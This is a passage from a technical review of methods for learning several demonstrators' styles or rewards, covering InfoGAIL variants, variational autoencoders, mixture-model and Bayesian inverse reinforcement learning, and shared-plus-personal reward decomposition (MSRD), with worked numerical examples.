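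Li and colleagues also report the average distance driven before a collision. It was 1,227 for the policy with all their improvements, 914 for GAIL and 1,204 for the human driver. None of the policies used a latent code, although the table lists the best one as InfoGAIL. The distances are therefore evidence for the other improvements, such as an extra reward for speed, but not for the method's ability to infer styles.

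The evidence on codes concerns manoeuvres. Li and colleagues chose the manoeuvres in advance and counted a code as correct if it matched the lane or side. They did not test whether codes could identify drivers. A driver who overtakes on both sides would appear under both codes, and two drivers who always overtake on the left would share a code.

### Styles that are not equally common

InfoGAIL's distribution of codes, p(c), must be chosen before training, and Li and colleagues made all codes equally likely. When some styles are more common than others, equally likely codes cannot match the styles one-to-one and also preserve their proportions. In the cup example, six people in ten pass the obstacle on the left. If code 1 always goes left, code 2 must also go left in a fifth of its runs, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the side is the only difference between runs, the code can carry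 at most 0.42 nats of information without distorting these proportions, compared with 0.69 for an even split. If only one person in ten goes right, the maximum is 0.07.

The policy can increase the information in two ways. It can take the rare route more often than people did, which the discriminator will penalise. Or it can use the code for another difference among people who take the common route, such as whether they tap the cup. In that case the rare route has no code of its own, and a user who selects code 2 mostly gets the common route with a tap.

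### Continuing what a driver has begun

Drawing the code at random also fails when a policy has to take over from a particular person. If an assisted car takes over from someone who drives fast and close to other cars, a random code will usually produce a different style.

*Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2017) addressed this with a variant called Burn-InfoGAIL. The recogniser predicts a code for each step of an initial stretch of driving, the burn-in demonstration. The most frequent prediction becomes the code for the rest of the run.

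The recogniser now produces the codes that it later has to predict, so it can always predict correctly by giving every driver the same code. Kuefler and Kochenderfer prevent this failure by adding a term that is largest when, averaged over all burn-in demonstrations, the recogniser uses every code equally often. When they set the term's weight to zero, every driver received the same code. With a weight of 500, the codes reflected the drivers' styles.

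They tested Burn-InfoGAIL on a simulated oval track. The drivers were programs with four settings: aggressive, passive, fast but keeping a large distance, and slow but tailgating. They measured agreement with the true styles using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On held-out demonstrations, Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38, InfoGAIL 0.16 and k-means 0. A support vector machine trained with labels scored 0.95, so the recordings contained nearly all the information needed to distinguish the four styles, and the methods without labels missed most of it.

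The inferred codes still helped the policies keep a style. Each policy drove for 30 seconds from where a burn-in demonstration ended, and Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the original car's position. GAIL matched the original speed for about 10 seconds and then drifted towards an average speed.

Four settings of a program probably differ more distinctly than four groups of people. Like InfoGAIL, the method assumes that all styles are equally common, since its extra term favours using all codes equally often. Kuefler and Kochenderfer suggest replacing that term with one that allows some styles to be more common than others, but leave this to later work.

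### Codes that capture phases of the task

The manoeuvres in Li and colleagues' experiments were short and recorded separately. In a longer demonstration, the clearest differences may be between phases of the task. One person reaching for a cup looks more like another person reaching for it than like either person putting it down. If the code can change during a demonstration, it is therefore likely to capture phases instead of people.

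Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, make such phases their goal. Their method has a code cₜ for each time step t. With InfoGAIL's bound, the recogniser would predict cₜ from the whole trajectory, but a robot has to choose its next code before the rest of the trajectory exists. They replace mutual information with directed information, which counts only what the past reveals about the next code. The new bound is

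L = Σₜ E[log q(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, τ₁, …, τₜ)] + H(c₁, c₂, …),

where τ₁, …, τₜ is the trajectory so far. The method also removes the need to assume how common each code is. Before the adversarial training, it fits another model to the demonstrations and uses the sequences of codes that this model infers.

In one experiment, the demonstrations traced a circle clockwise and then retraced it anticlockwise, so the same position called for opposite directions at different times. The two codes represented the two directions only after Sharma and colleagues added a penalty for switching codes. Without it, the model divided the path into semicircles, which they accept is also a valid solution, though not the intuitive one.

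For a simulated hopping robot, the codes followed the jump, flight and landing. For a simulated arm moving an object, they separated picking it up from placing it. Neither this method nor GAIL learned to grasp the object until Sharma and colleagues added a direct penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions. With that penalty, their method succeeded much more often than GAIL.

Codes of this kind describe what everyone's demonstrations have in common. They can still help separate styles, because comparing how two people grasp an object reveals more about style than comparing how one person grasps it with how another places it.

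### Variational autoencoders and unused codes

A variational autoencoder infers a code directly from a recording. One network, the encoder, reads all or part of a demonstration and outputs a distribution q over vectors z. Another, the decoder, is a policy that predicts the actions from the states and z. For a demonstration d, training minimises

−E[Σ log π(a | s, z)] + β × KL(q(z | d), p(z)).

The first term penalises poor predictions of the actions in d. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The KL term keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed distribution p(z), usually a bell curve, so that a user can later draw new codes from p(z).

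This training needs no simulator, but the policy tends to drift into unfamiliar states, as behaviour-cloned policies do. In Kuefler and Kochenderfer's driving test, such a policy kept an appropriate speed for 30 seconds, which shows that its code captured part of the style, but it was off the road for 76% of time steps, compared with 7% for Burn-InfoGAIL.

The divergence penalty discourages use of the code, the opposite effect to InfoGAIL's information term. Datres and colleagues work out when the penalty is too large for policies whose encoder reads one block of actions. The average penalty D is the information that z carries about the actions beyond what the state reveals, plus any mismatch between the encoder's overall output and p(z). To reproduce K equally common strategies without error, z must carry at least ln K, so D ≥ ln K. This lower bound is 0.69 for two strategies and 2.77 for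 sixteen.

A policy that ignores z can have a penalty of zero. Call its prediction loss L₀. The best policy cannot have a higher total loss than this one, so if prediction losses are never negative, βD ≤ L₀. Together, the two inequalities require

β ≤ L₀ / ln K.

For two routes and an L₀ of 1.4, β can be at most about 2. Several of Datres and colleagues' runs lost strategies even with β below the limit. A low β also makes it easier for the encoder to use regions of z that p(z) rarely produces. A user who draws codes from p(z) will then miss some strategies or get codes the decoder was not trained on.

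The popular robot policy ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) has a default β of 10, and Datres and colleagues conclude that it will probably learn a single strategy. *Physical AI* points out that ACT also sets z to the centre of p(z) whenever it controls a robot. Its good results therefore do not show that it can choose among strategies.

An encoder that reads a whole demonstration can retain more information. If training adds up the prediction errors over all steps but applies the penalty once per demonstration, encoding a persistent habit can reduce the total error by many times the penalty it adds. Encoding a motion that occurs once, such as the tap on the cup, reduces the error much less, so the encoder is more likely to omit it.

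Choosing codes from a fixed list avoids the bell curve but can leave most of the list unused. *Weakly Supervised Discovery of Motion Styles for Compositional Robot Control* (2026) reports a model of this kind that used only 17 of its 256 codes and assigned 51.5% of short stretches of motion to a single code.

### Ruling out differences irrelevant to the task

InfoGAIL has the opposite weakness, since its information term rewards any difference the recogniser can detect. If the policy waves the robot's hand on the way to the shelf under one code and keeps it still under the other, L_I can be as high as it is for the left and right routes, and only the discriminator discourages the waving.

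*Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in a simulated maze. The demonstrations share a start and an end point but cross the middle at different heights. When the information term had a large weight, InfoGAIL's recogniser assigned many unrelated codes to places near the start. Some of the resulting paths bunched together, and others departed from the demonstrations in arbitrary ways. An existing remedy limits how much the code can change between nearby state-action pairs. With this limit, the paths spread out evenly, but many did not lead to the goal.

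Their own method, Guided Strategy Discovery, makes this limit depend on a learned function f(s, a) between 0 and 1, which estimates how relevant a pair is to the task. Codes are now continuous vectors. Write x and x′ for two consecutive pairs and μ(x) for the code that the recogniser assigns to x. The constraint is

f(x) × ‖μ(x) − μ(x′)‖ ≤ f(x) × λ_C × ‖x − x′‖ × f(x′),

where the double bars denote distance and λ_C is a constant. Suppose λ_C is 1 and the pairs are 0.5 apart. If f(x′) is 0.9, the code may change by up to 0.45. If f(x′) is 0.1, it may change by only 0.05. A move into an irrelevant region therefore hardly changes the code, so the policy gains little by using that region to distinguish one style from another.

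Although the factor f(x) appears on both sides, it affects training because the penalty is proportional to the violation, so a small f(x) makes the penalty small. Without this factor, neighbouring irrelevant pairs would all have to share one code, which could differ from the codes of relevant pairs and so make visiting the irrelevant region a recognisable style.

The discriminator supplies f. In this method it also receives a code z, and high values mean that a pair looks like a demonstrator's:

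D(s, a, z) = σ(λ_S [f(s, a) + g(s, a, z)] + b).

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, λ_S is a constant, b is a learned offset, and g depends on the code. A penalty on g² pushes as much as possible into f. Sreeramdass and colleagues adapt this idea from Chen and colleagues' method of splitting rewards. They expect f to be high wherever all demonstrators go and across the whole range in which the demonstrators differ, including the gaps between demonstrations. A convention will also get a high f, because everyone in the data follows it.

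They tested the method on three simulated tasks with scripted demonstrators, each of which varied one number:

- The running speed of a two-legged robot.
- The place where a robot arm puts an object.
- The distance that a car keeps when it overtakes.

They divided the range of each number into five equal intervals. To test interpolation, they trained on intervals 1, 3 and 5 and tested on 2 and 4. To test extrapolation, they trained on 2 and 4 and tested on 1 and 5. Each training interval had only five demonstrations. For each target value, they sampled up to 50 codes, ran the policy with each, and measured how close the best run came to the target.

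With 50 codes, Guided Strategy Discovery's error was 18.3% lower than the next best method's for interpolation and 24.6% lower for extrapolation. It had no clear lead when interpolating running speeds, and methods with the simpler limit on code changes came close when placing objects. Taking the best of 50 runs shows only that a suitable code exists, and a user would still have to find it.

In another test, an expert guided a real robot arm through two table tennis strokes, a push and a lob, and a simulated arm learned from the recordings. Guided Strategy Discovery hit the ball successfully more often than the other versions of InfoGAIL and produced the widest variety of ball heights. Because all the strokes came from one expert, the test does not show whether the method can separate several people's styles. Sreeramdass and colleagues also note that f relies on demonstrators going where the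 task requires, which unskilled ones may not do.

### Recovering strategies and people

In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) apply InfoGAIL's information term to a diffusion policy that has already learned from demonstrations. They freeze the policy and train a small network to choose its input noise according to a code. A recogniser predicts the code from the states the robot reaches rather than from its actions, because different joint movements can produce nearly the same hand motion. The frozen policy still generates every action, so the codes mostly select among behaviours it has already learned. This makes invented behaviours such as the waving hand less likely.

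With four codes available, the estimated information was 0.00 for a policy trained on demonstrations with one goal, 0.58 for two goals and 1.06 for four. The maximum for four equally common goals is ln 4, or 1.39. Further training often leaves a policy with only one strategy, so Longhini and colleagues used the information as an extra reward during that training. On Jia and colleagues' task with 24 routes, the original policy succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on 20 routes. After ordinary further training, between 1 and 6 routes met that standard, depending on the training method. With the extra reward, between 7 and 10 did. The codes in this experiment stand for routes, and the demonstrations came from a motion planner, so it did not involve people's styles.

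Identifying individual demonstrators is harder. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes a case where it is possible without labels: each demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, and wherever demonstrators disagree, no two choose the same action. An algorithm can then find the states with conflicting actions and link actions that occur in the same recording. If ten people split between two routes around an obstacle, the second condition fails, and their choices at that fork would reveal at most two groups.

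*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, June 2026) attempts the general case. It gives every recording its own vector and trains a shared network to predict actions from states and that vector. For a new recording, the method freezes the network and fits only the vector. This resembles how Tang and colleagues adapt their chess model to a new player, except that here the learner does not know which recordings come from the same person. The paper also measures directly whether the vectors identify who acted.

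Fitting the vector to the actions is supposed to prevent a shortcut. An encoder can often recognise people by the situations they appear in, such as the room where an operator works, without learning how they act. Kang and Narasimhan therefore tested the vectors on situations that differed from the training data, such as a different racetrack. After training, they used the real names to fit a simple classifier that predicted the person from the vector:

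| Data | Kang and Narasimhan's method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 drivers | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| Robot operators | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Chess players | 50.2% | 69.6% |

The method was best only for the racing drivers, and even there it misidentified four out of five recordings. Kang and Narasimhan suggest that the other methods benefited from shortcuts in the chess and robot data, such as repeated openings and typical ranges of movement. The robot result is also fragile. Most scores for that dataset are exactly 50%, 75% or 100%, which suggests a very small test.

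In a controlled test, a simulated hopping robot followed policies from different stages of training. With the longest recordings, Kang and Narasimhan's method identified the policy every time, while the best alternative identified it 76% of the time. The method assumes that one fixed policy produced each recording, so it assigns a single vector even when a person changes strategy midway.

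## Grouping demonstrators with mixture models

A latent code can represent almost any difference between recordings. Mixture models assume more narrowly that people fall into a small number K of types, and that everyone of the same type follows the same policy or pursues the same reward. The learner must infer the types, how common each one is, and which type each person belongs to.

Write ρₖ for the share of people who belong to type k and πₖ for that type's policy. Leaving out factors that are the same for every type, the probability of everything demonstrator i did is

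P(i) = Σₖ ρₖ × Π πₖ(a | s),

where the product runs over all of that person's recorded choices. The model draws a type once and keeps it for the whole product, whereas a policy with mixture outputs draws again at every step. If the recordings carry no names, the learner can treat each recording as if it came from a different person.

### Alternating between memberships and rewards

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fitted such a mixture to rewards. Each type has a vector of weights θₖ on a list of features, such as speed and collisions. The weights determine Qₖ(s, a), the total reward that a person of type k can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. People of that type choose better actions more often:

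πₖ(a | s) = exp(βQₖ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQₖ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions a′ and β sets how reliably people choose the best one.

The learner would find the rewards easily if it knew the memberships, and the memberships if it knew the rewards. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with random guesses and alternates between the two:

1. For each demonstrator i and type k, calculate the probability of membership, zᵢₖ = ρₖ Π πₖ(a | s) / P(i).
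2. Set each share ρₖ to the average of zᵢₖ over all demonstrators. Then choose the weights θₖ that maximise Σᵢ zᵢₖ Σ log πₖ(a | s), which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with each person's data weighted by membership.

Suppose type A passes an obstacle on the left in 80% of attempts and type B in 30%, and the two types are equally common. One person goes left three times. After the first attempt, the probability that this person is type A is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. After the second it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or 0.88, and after the third 0.95. If the third attempt had gone right, the probability would have dropped to 0.67. Each left multiplies the odds of type A by 0.8/0.3 and each right by 0.2/0.7, so 16 lefts and 4 rights would put the odds at about 44,000 to 1. Without information that the three left-hand attempts came from one person, a learner would assign type A a probability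 of only 0.73 for each attempt.

A second person goes left once and right twice, and has a 0.18 probability of belonging to type A. With both people included, the new share of type A is (0.95 + 0.18)/2, or 0.56. Its new rate of going left is the weighted number of lefts divided by the weighted number of choices, (0.95 × 3 + 0.18 × 1)/(0.95 × 3 + 0.18 × 3), or 0.89. With β = 1, the difference in reward between left and right grows from ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, to ln(0.89/0.11), or 2.1. In longer tasks, a reward also affects the choices that lead up to it, so it can't be calculated directly from the rate of each choice. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues instead adjust the reward weights in small steps.

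They first tested the method on 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. Five paths came from a simulated expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The method grouped the paths correctly, except for some that fitted both experts. It gave one path by the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of coming from the other expert. That is sensible, but *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) argues that existing methods fail to recover the rewards when types share some demonstrations.

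In a second test, one person drove a simulated car in four assigned styles, such as avoiding collisions but not minding going off the road. The learner then drove for a newcomer with one of these styles. From a short recording, it calculated the probability that the newcomer belonged to each type, and it averaged the types' rewards using those probabilities as weights. This worked better than learning from the newcomer's recording alone or from everyone's recordings pooled together. Averaging rewards is also safer than averaging actions. If one type values the left route and the other the right, and both assign a collision a reward of −10, the average does too, and the car takes one of the two routes.

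This kind of EM calculates Q for every state, so it is limited to tasks with few, discrete states. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) replaces the reward-learning step with one that works on continuous states, so the same alternating procedure can group students or patients described by hundreds of measurements.

### Letting the number of types grow

EM needs the number of types in advance, but a Dirichlet process does not, because it always leaves some probability for a type nobody has shown yet. The algorithm in Choi and Kim (2012), *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, reconsiders the type of one recording at a time. Before looking at the behaviour in that recording, it gives each existing type a probability proportional to the number of other recordings of that type, and a new type a probability proportional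 to a constant α. With nine other recordings split six to three and α = 1, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The algorithm proposes a type at random with these probabilities, and tends to accept it if that type's reward fits the recording well. It then makes a small random change to each type's reward, biased towards a better fit, and starts again. Many rounds produce a range of plausible groupings rather than one.

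The choice of α still builds in an assumption about the number of types. With α = 1, the expected number of types is about three for 10 recordings and five for 100, before taking into account what anyone did in them.

Choi and Kim compared their method with EM on nine recordings by three simulated drivers. They measured how much value a policy loses, by the driver's own reward, when it follows the learned reward instead:

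| Method | Value lost | Types found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each recording | 0.52 | – |
| EM with at most 3 types | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with at most 6 types | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when it had exactly the right number of types. If it starts from a bad initial guess, one type can end up covering two drivers while another covers none, and extra types make it more likely that every driver gets one. Learning from each recording separately did much better than EM with the exact number of types, so grouping drivers badly can be worse than not grouping them at all.

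The harder test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three recordings from each of four players. All four tried to reach the end of the level. Along the way, one collected coins and killed enemies, one only collected coins, one only killed enemies, and one did neither. The Dirichlet process found five types. It grouped one of the coin collector's recordings with the player who did both, and split the enemy killer's three recordings between two types. EM mixed up more of the players, even after 100 restarts.

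A recent version, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026), recovered two simulated types perfectly, scoring 1 on an index where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The comparison method, maximum-entropy learning with one reward for everybody, was bound to score 0 because it puts everyone in one group. The result confirms that the Bayesian method can separate two clean types on a small grid, which is a much simpler problem than separating human operators.

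### People on a continuum

Some differences between demonstrators are continuous. For example, people may vary smoothly in how much time they will give up for a wider gap around an obstacle. A mixture model has to divide that range into bands, and more data will support more bands. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use a hierarchical model, which gives each demonstration its own reward and assumes that all these rewards come from one population distribution, which the learner also has to estimate.

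Their simplest algorithm draws many candidate populations at random. From each, it draws a reward for every demonstration and a number for how reliably that demonstrator picks the best action, then weights the candidates by how probable they make the recordings. A short recording leaves the estimate of a person's reward near what is typical of the population, and a longer one can move it further away, as with the habitual cup placements earlier. Because reliability has its own number, the model can also attribute erratic behaviour to low reliability instead of an unusual preference.

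Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested this on randomly generated tasks, with one 50-step simulated demonstration for each reward. The hierarchical model's advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, because it learned the population better. A model that assumed a single common reward slowly got worse.

Whether to group demonstrators into types or place them on a continuum depends on how they differ. A population distribution with a single peak suits differences in pace or caution, but is a poor fit for left and right routes, because a person halfway between the two groups would count as the most typical.

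### A robot that works out its partner's type

*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) applied clustering to people who work alongside a robot. In its task, a person placed screws and a robot drilled them. Eighteen people each demonstrated three times how they wanted the robot to act. The clustering represented each type by a table of probabilities for the next action given the last one. It used a "hard" form of EM, which assigns each sequence wholly to its most likely type.

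Nikolaidis and colleagues found two types of people. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" people wanted the robot to drill each screw at once. The order in which people placed the screws did not affect the grouping. When the researchers left each person out in turn and then classified them, the result agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. They attribute this accuracy to how different the two types were.

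*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) is the larger study. A robot arm held a box while a person refinished one side of the box. Clustering demonstrations from 15 people gave four types, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether it also tilted and moved down. Inverse reinforcement learning was then used to learn a reward function for each type. During the task, the robot updated the probability of each type from its partner's hand movements and moved the box once one type was likely enough.

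Another 36 people tried three versions of the robot, and the analysis covered 30 of them. Participants directed the first version by voice, the second used types and rewards that an expert had written by hand, and the third used the learned ones. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions with the learned rewards than with voice control (p < 0.01). They also found the robot more responsive with learned rewards than with hand-written ones (p = 0.01). The average times were 102.8 seconds with learned rewards, 111.4 with hand-written ones and 107.4 with voice control, but the differences were not statistically significant. Times varied much less with learned rewards (standard deviation 8 seconds) than with voice control (33 seconds).

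Each participant worked from four positions, and the averages don't show how the results differed between them. The learned robot was faster than voice control at two positions and slower at a third, where a few simple commands were enough to move the box.

### How many choices per person recovery takes

A different mixture might fit the data equally well, so a good fit does not prove that the types are real. A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, apart from the numbering of the types. Identifiability depends heavily on how many choices the learner sees from each person.

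With one attempt per person, data from the two equally common types that go left 80% and 30% of the time show only that 55% of attempts go left, which would also be true if everyone went left 55% of the time. With two attempts per person, the data also show that 36.5% of people go left twice. That rules out a single type, but a population in which 80% of people go left 67.5% of the time and 20% go left 5% of the time would give the same two figures. A third attempt separates the two populations, because 27.0% of people go left three times in the first and 24.6% in the second. If each person's attempts are independent and there are two types, three attempts per person are enough.

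Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, prove results of this kind for the models that economists use for repeated decisions. In a simple case, three periods of observation suffice under these conditions:

- The situation changes from one period to the next in the same way for every type.
- The observed circumstances can take at least as many values as there are types.
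- Changes in the circumstances affect the types' choices differently enough.

In the cup example, the circumstances could be the obstacle's position. To separate three types, a team would need to record each person with at least three obstacle positions, and the types would have to respond differently to the changes. A thousand recordings with the obstacle in one place would not meet these conditions.

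A person's last choice may also influence the next one. Someone who goes left five times in a row may prefer the left or may be repeating what worked. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that the types can still be recovered with about six periods if the choice rule stays the same over time and depends on the past only through the previous period.

These theorems concern the population and assume an unlimited number of people. Even then, three choices may leave an individual's type in doubt, as with the person who went left twice and right once. Robot datasets usually have many demonstrations from few people instead. Fifty demonstrations from each of six operators may be plenty to tell the operators apart, but six people provide very little evidence about which types exist or how common they are. The theorems also cover only how each type chooses, not why, so the rewards remain ambiguous.

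### Where the groups go wrong

With too few types, different people have to share a reward that fits none of them well. Having too many types does less damage. When Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed five types for their two experts on the grid, EM produced two distinct policies and three copies. However, the copies waste data, and someone still has to identify them.

For the screw-drilling task, Nikolaidis and colleagues tried every number of types from 2 to 10. They scored each by the log-probability of the data minus a complexity penalty of (p/2) ln n, where p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of sequences. If there are six possible actions, each type's table has 6 × 5 = 30 free parameters. With 54 sequences, an extra type therefore has to raise the log-probability by about 60 to be worth adding.

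EM also depends on its starting guesses. If two types start out identical, every person belongs to both in the same proportions, so both receive the same update and never separate. Less extreme starts can still leave two people permanently merged. Nikolaidis and colleagues restarted EM 20 times for each number of types. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, instead cluster the demonstrations by their features and start EM from those clusters.

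Another problem arises when people change type. Suppose someone behaves like type A for ten attempts, choosing left eight times, and like type B for the next ten, choosing left three times. The first half alone gives a probability of 0.995 for type A, and the second half gives 0.003. All 20 attempts together give 0.38, which describes neither half. Treating each attempt as if it came from a different person allows for the change but loses the benefit of observing the same person repeatedly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) presents a method between these two, which learns how likely people are to switch from one reward to another, even within a recording. Ordinary EM clustering is a special case of that method.

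Groups can also reflect where a recording was made instead of who made it. In the box study, the researchers told participants where to stand and which side of the box to refinish, and they note that preferences depended on position. The division between left and right types therefore probably reflects the instructions more than anyone's style. Modeling each group with its own reward does not prevent this problem. If half the recordings start near the window and half near the door, a mixture can often improve its fit by giving each region its own reward, because no recording tests the window reward near the door. Recording every person from every starting position and giving each person a single type keeps the types from following position, because everyone then has the same mix of positions.

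### What separate rewards leave out

A mixture over rewards also has to attribute every difference between people to a difference in what they want. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study people who share one reward but discount the future at different rates. Suppose everyone can have a reward of 4 now or 10 after ten steps. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a step values the later reward at 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or 6.0, and waits. Someone who discounts it by 15% values the later reward at 2.0 and takes the 4 now. A mixture would put these two people in different groups with different goals.

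The larger problem is that each type's reward is fitted separately. Chen and colleagues criticize the clustering method of Nikolaidis and colleagues for this, because it ignores how the learned rewards relate to each other. In the *Mario Bros* data, all four players wanted to finish the level, but the method estimated the value of finishing separately for each type. With four equally common types, each estimate uses a quarter of the data, so its typical error is about twice as large as it would be with all the data.

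Fitting a separate reward for each type and comparing them afterwards does not reliably recover the common part. Suppose a cup can end up on the shelf or on the table. One type's fitted reward is 5 for the shelf and 0 for the table, and another's is 0 for the shelf and −5 for the table. Both types prefer the shelf by the same amount and will behave identically, yet their fitted rewards differ at both places. To find what the types share, a learner has to fit a common reward together with the separate ones, as Chen and colleagues do.

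## Splitting the reward into a shared and a personal part

Chen and colleagues fit one reward for everybody together with an additional reward for each strategy. Their method, Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives strategy i the reward

Rᵢ(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + αᵢPᵢ(s, a),

where R₀ is the shared reward, Pᵢ is the personal reward and αᵢ is a weight that an engineer sets beforehand. R₀ and each Pᵢ are separate neural networks.

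In the shelf and table example, a joint fit removes the spurious difference between the two types. It can give both types a shared reward of 5 for the shelf and 0 for the table, with personal rewards of zero. Every recording then helps to estimate R₀, whichever strategy it shows.

MSRD needs a strategy label for each recording. It also assumes that all demonstrators perform nearly as well as possible and put the task ahead of their own preferences.

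### The adversarial learner underneath

MSRD builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like adversarial imitation, AIRL trains a discriminator against a policy, but it constructs the discriminator from a reward function f:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here D is the estimated probability that a demonstrator, rather than the policy π, produced the pair. Suppose f is ln 0.8 for an action that the policy takes with probability 0.2. Then D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. If the policy learns to take the action 80% of the time, D falls to 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the demonstrator. Training the discriminator to classify pairs also trains f, the reward that the policy learns to maximise.

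MSRD trains one policy πᵢ for each strategy and uses R₀ + αᵢPᵢ as f. The reward networks maximise

Σᵢ { E_demo[log Dᵢ] + E_π[log(1 − Dᵢ)] − αᵢ E_π‖Pᵢ‖ },

where E_demo averages over the recordings of strategy i and E_π over the pairs that πᵢ produces. The first two terms measure how well the discriminator classifies. They cannot determine the split, because moving some reward from R₀ into every personal term leaves each Rᵢ unchanged. The last term does that job by penalising the personal rewards.

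The weight αᵢ can change how fast the networks learn, but not which split has the lowest penalty. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger αᵢ gives the personal reward more influence and therefore needs a stronger penalty. These two effects cancel because the penalty αᵢ‖Pᵢ‖ is exactly the size of αᵢPᵢ, the personal term's contribution.

Training repeats these steps for each strategy in turn:

1. Run πᵢ to collect some trajectories, and sample as many recordings with the label i.
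2. Adjust R₀ and Pᵢ to increase the objective above.
3. Score the collected trajectories with R₀ + αᵢPᵢ.
4. Improve πᵢ by reinforcement learning on those scores, with a bonus for varied actions.

An engineer can also save up the changes to R₀ and apply them after each pass through all the strategies, which makes training steadier.

Chen and colleagues first considered learning each Rᵢ as a complete reward and pulling it towards a separate R₀. They judged this inefficient because an untrained R₀ would hinder the learning of every Rᵢ. Adding the two networks' outputs instead lets R₀ learn directly from the discriminator's errors.

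### Which habits end up in the shared reward

The penalty determines how much of a habit ends up in R₀. Suppose a learner already knows each person's reward for tapping the cup, which is 1 for the seven people who tap and 0 for the other three, and treats each person as a separate strategy with equal weight. If the shared reward for a tap is c, the personal rewards are 1 − c for the seven and −c for the three.

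A squared penalty adds up to

7(1 − c)² + 3c².

Its slope, 20c − 14, is zero at c = 0.7, which is the mean of the ten rewards. R₀ therefore keeps 0.7 of the habit.

An absolute penalty adds up to

7|1 − c| + 3|c|.

For c between 0 and 1, the penalty is 7 − 4c. It is smallest at c = 1, where it equals 3, compared with 4.2 at c = 0.7. The best c is now the median of the ten rewards, so R₀ includes the whole habit, and the three people who do not tap each get a personal reward of −1 for tapping.

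MSRD's published formula penalizes a norm, which for a single number P is √(P²) = |P|, so it selects the median. Chen and colleagues call the term "L2-regularization", which often means a squared penalty. An implementation that squares the output would select the mean instead. Guided Strategy Discovery uses a squared penalty.

If tapping has no downside, a robot that maximises R₀ alone will tap whether the reward for tapping is 0.7 or 1, since both are above zero. The choice of penalty matters more for rare habits. When only three people in ten tap, the squared penalty leaves a reward of 0.3, so the robot still taps, whereas the absolute penalty leaves a reward of 0.

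That advantage of the absolute penalty depends on equal weights, which MSRD does not use. It averages each personal reward over the pairs that the strategy's own policy visits, and policies rarely visit actions that their demonstrators avoid. Suppose the policies of people with the habit tap in 90% of runs and the others tap in 10%. With three tappers, the absolute penalty becomes

3 × 0.9|1 − c| + 7 × 0.1|c|,

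which is lowest at c = 1. R₀ now contains the entire habit of a minority. The other seven need a personal reward of −1 to cancel it, but they tap so seldom that this adds little to the penalty.

The table shows the part of the habit that R₀ keeps under each rule:

| Who taps | Squared, equal weights | Absolute, equal weights | Squared, weighted by visits | Absolute, weighted by visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
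| All ten people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven in ten | 0.7 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Three in ten | 0.3 | 0 | 0.79 | 1 |
| One in ten | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| One of two labelled strategies | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row applies when an engineer puts all the tappers under one label and everyone else under another. MSRD sums the penalty over labels, so each label counts once, no matter how many people it covers. The first row describes a convention, which goes entirely into R₀ under every rule.

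In real training, the learner has to estimate the individual rewards, and the policies change as it does so. The penalty also trades off against classification accuracy, so the learner may leave out small personal differences altogether.

### Tests with simulated strategies and table tennis

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart moves left and right to balance a pendulum, and the true task reward increases as the pendulum gets closer to upright. In the other, a one-legged robot called a hopper earns reward for moving forward quickly. They used 20 strategies for the pendulum, most of which held it at different angles, and two, hopping and crawling, for the hopper.

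They then scored new trajectories of varying quality with the learned rewards. MSRD's shared reward correlated with the true task reward at 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the hopper. A single AIRL reward learned from the pooled demonstrations reached 0.51 and 0.89, because it mixed the task with the preferences of some strategies.

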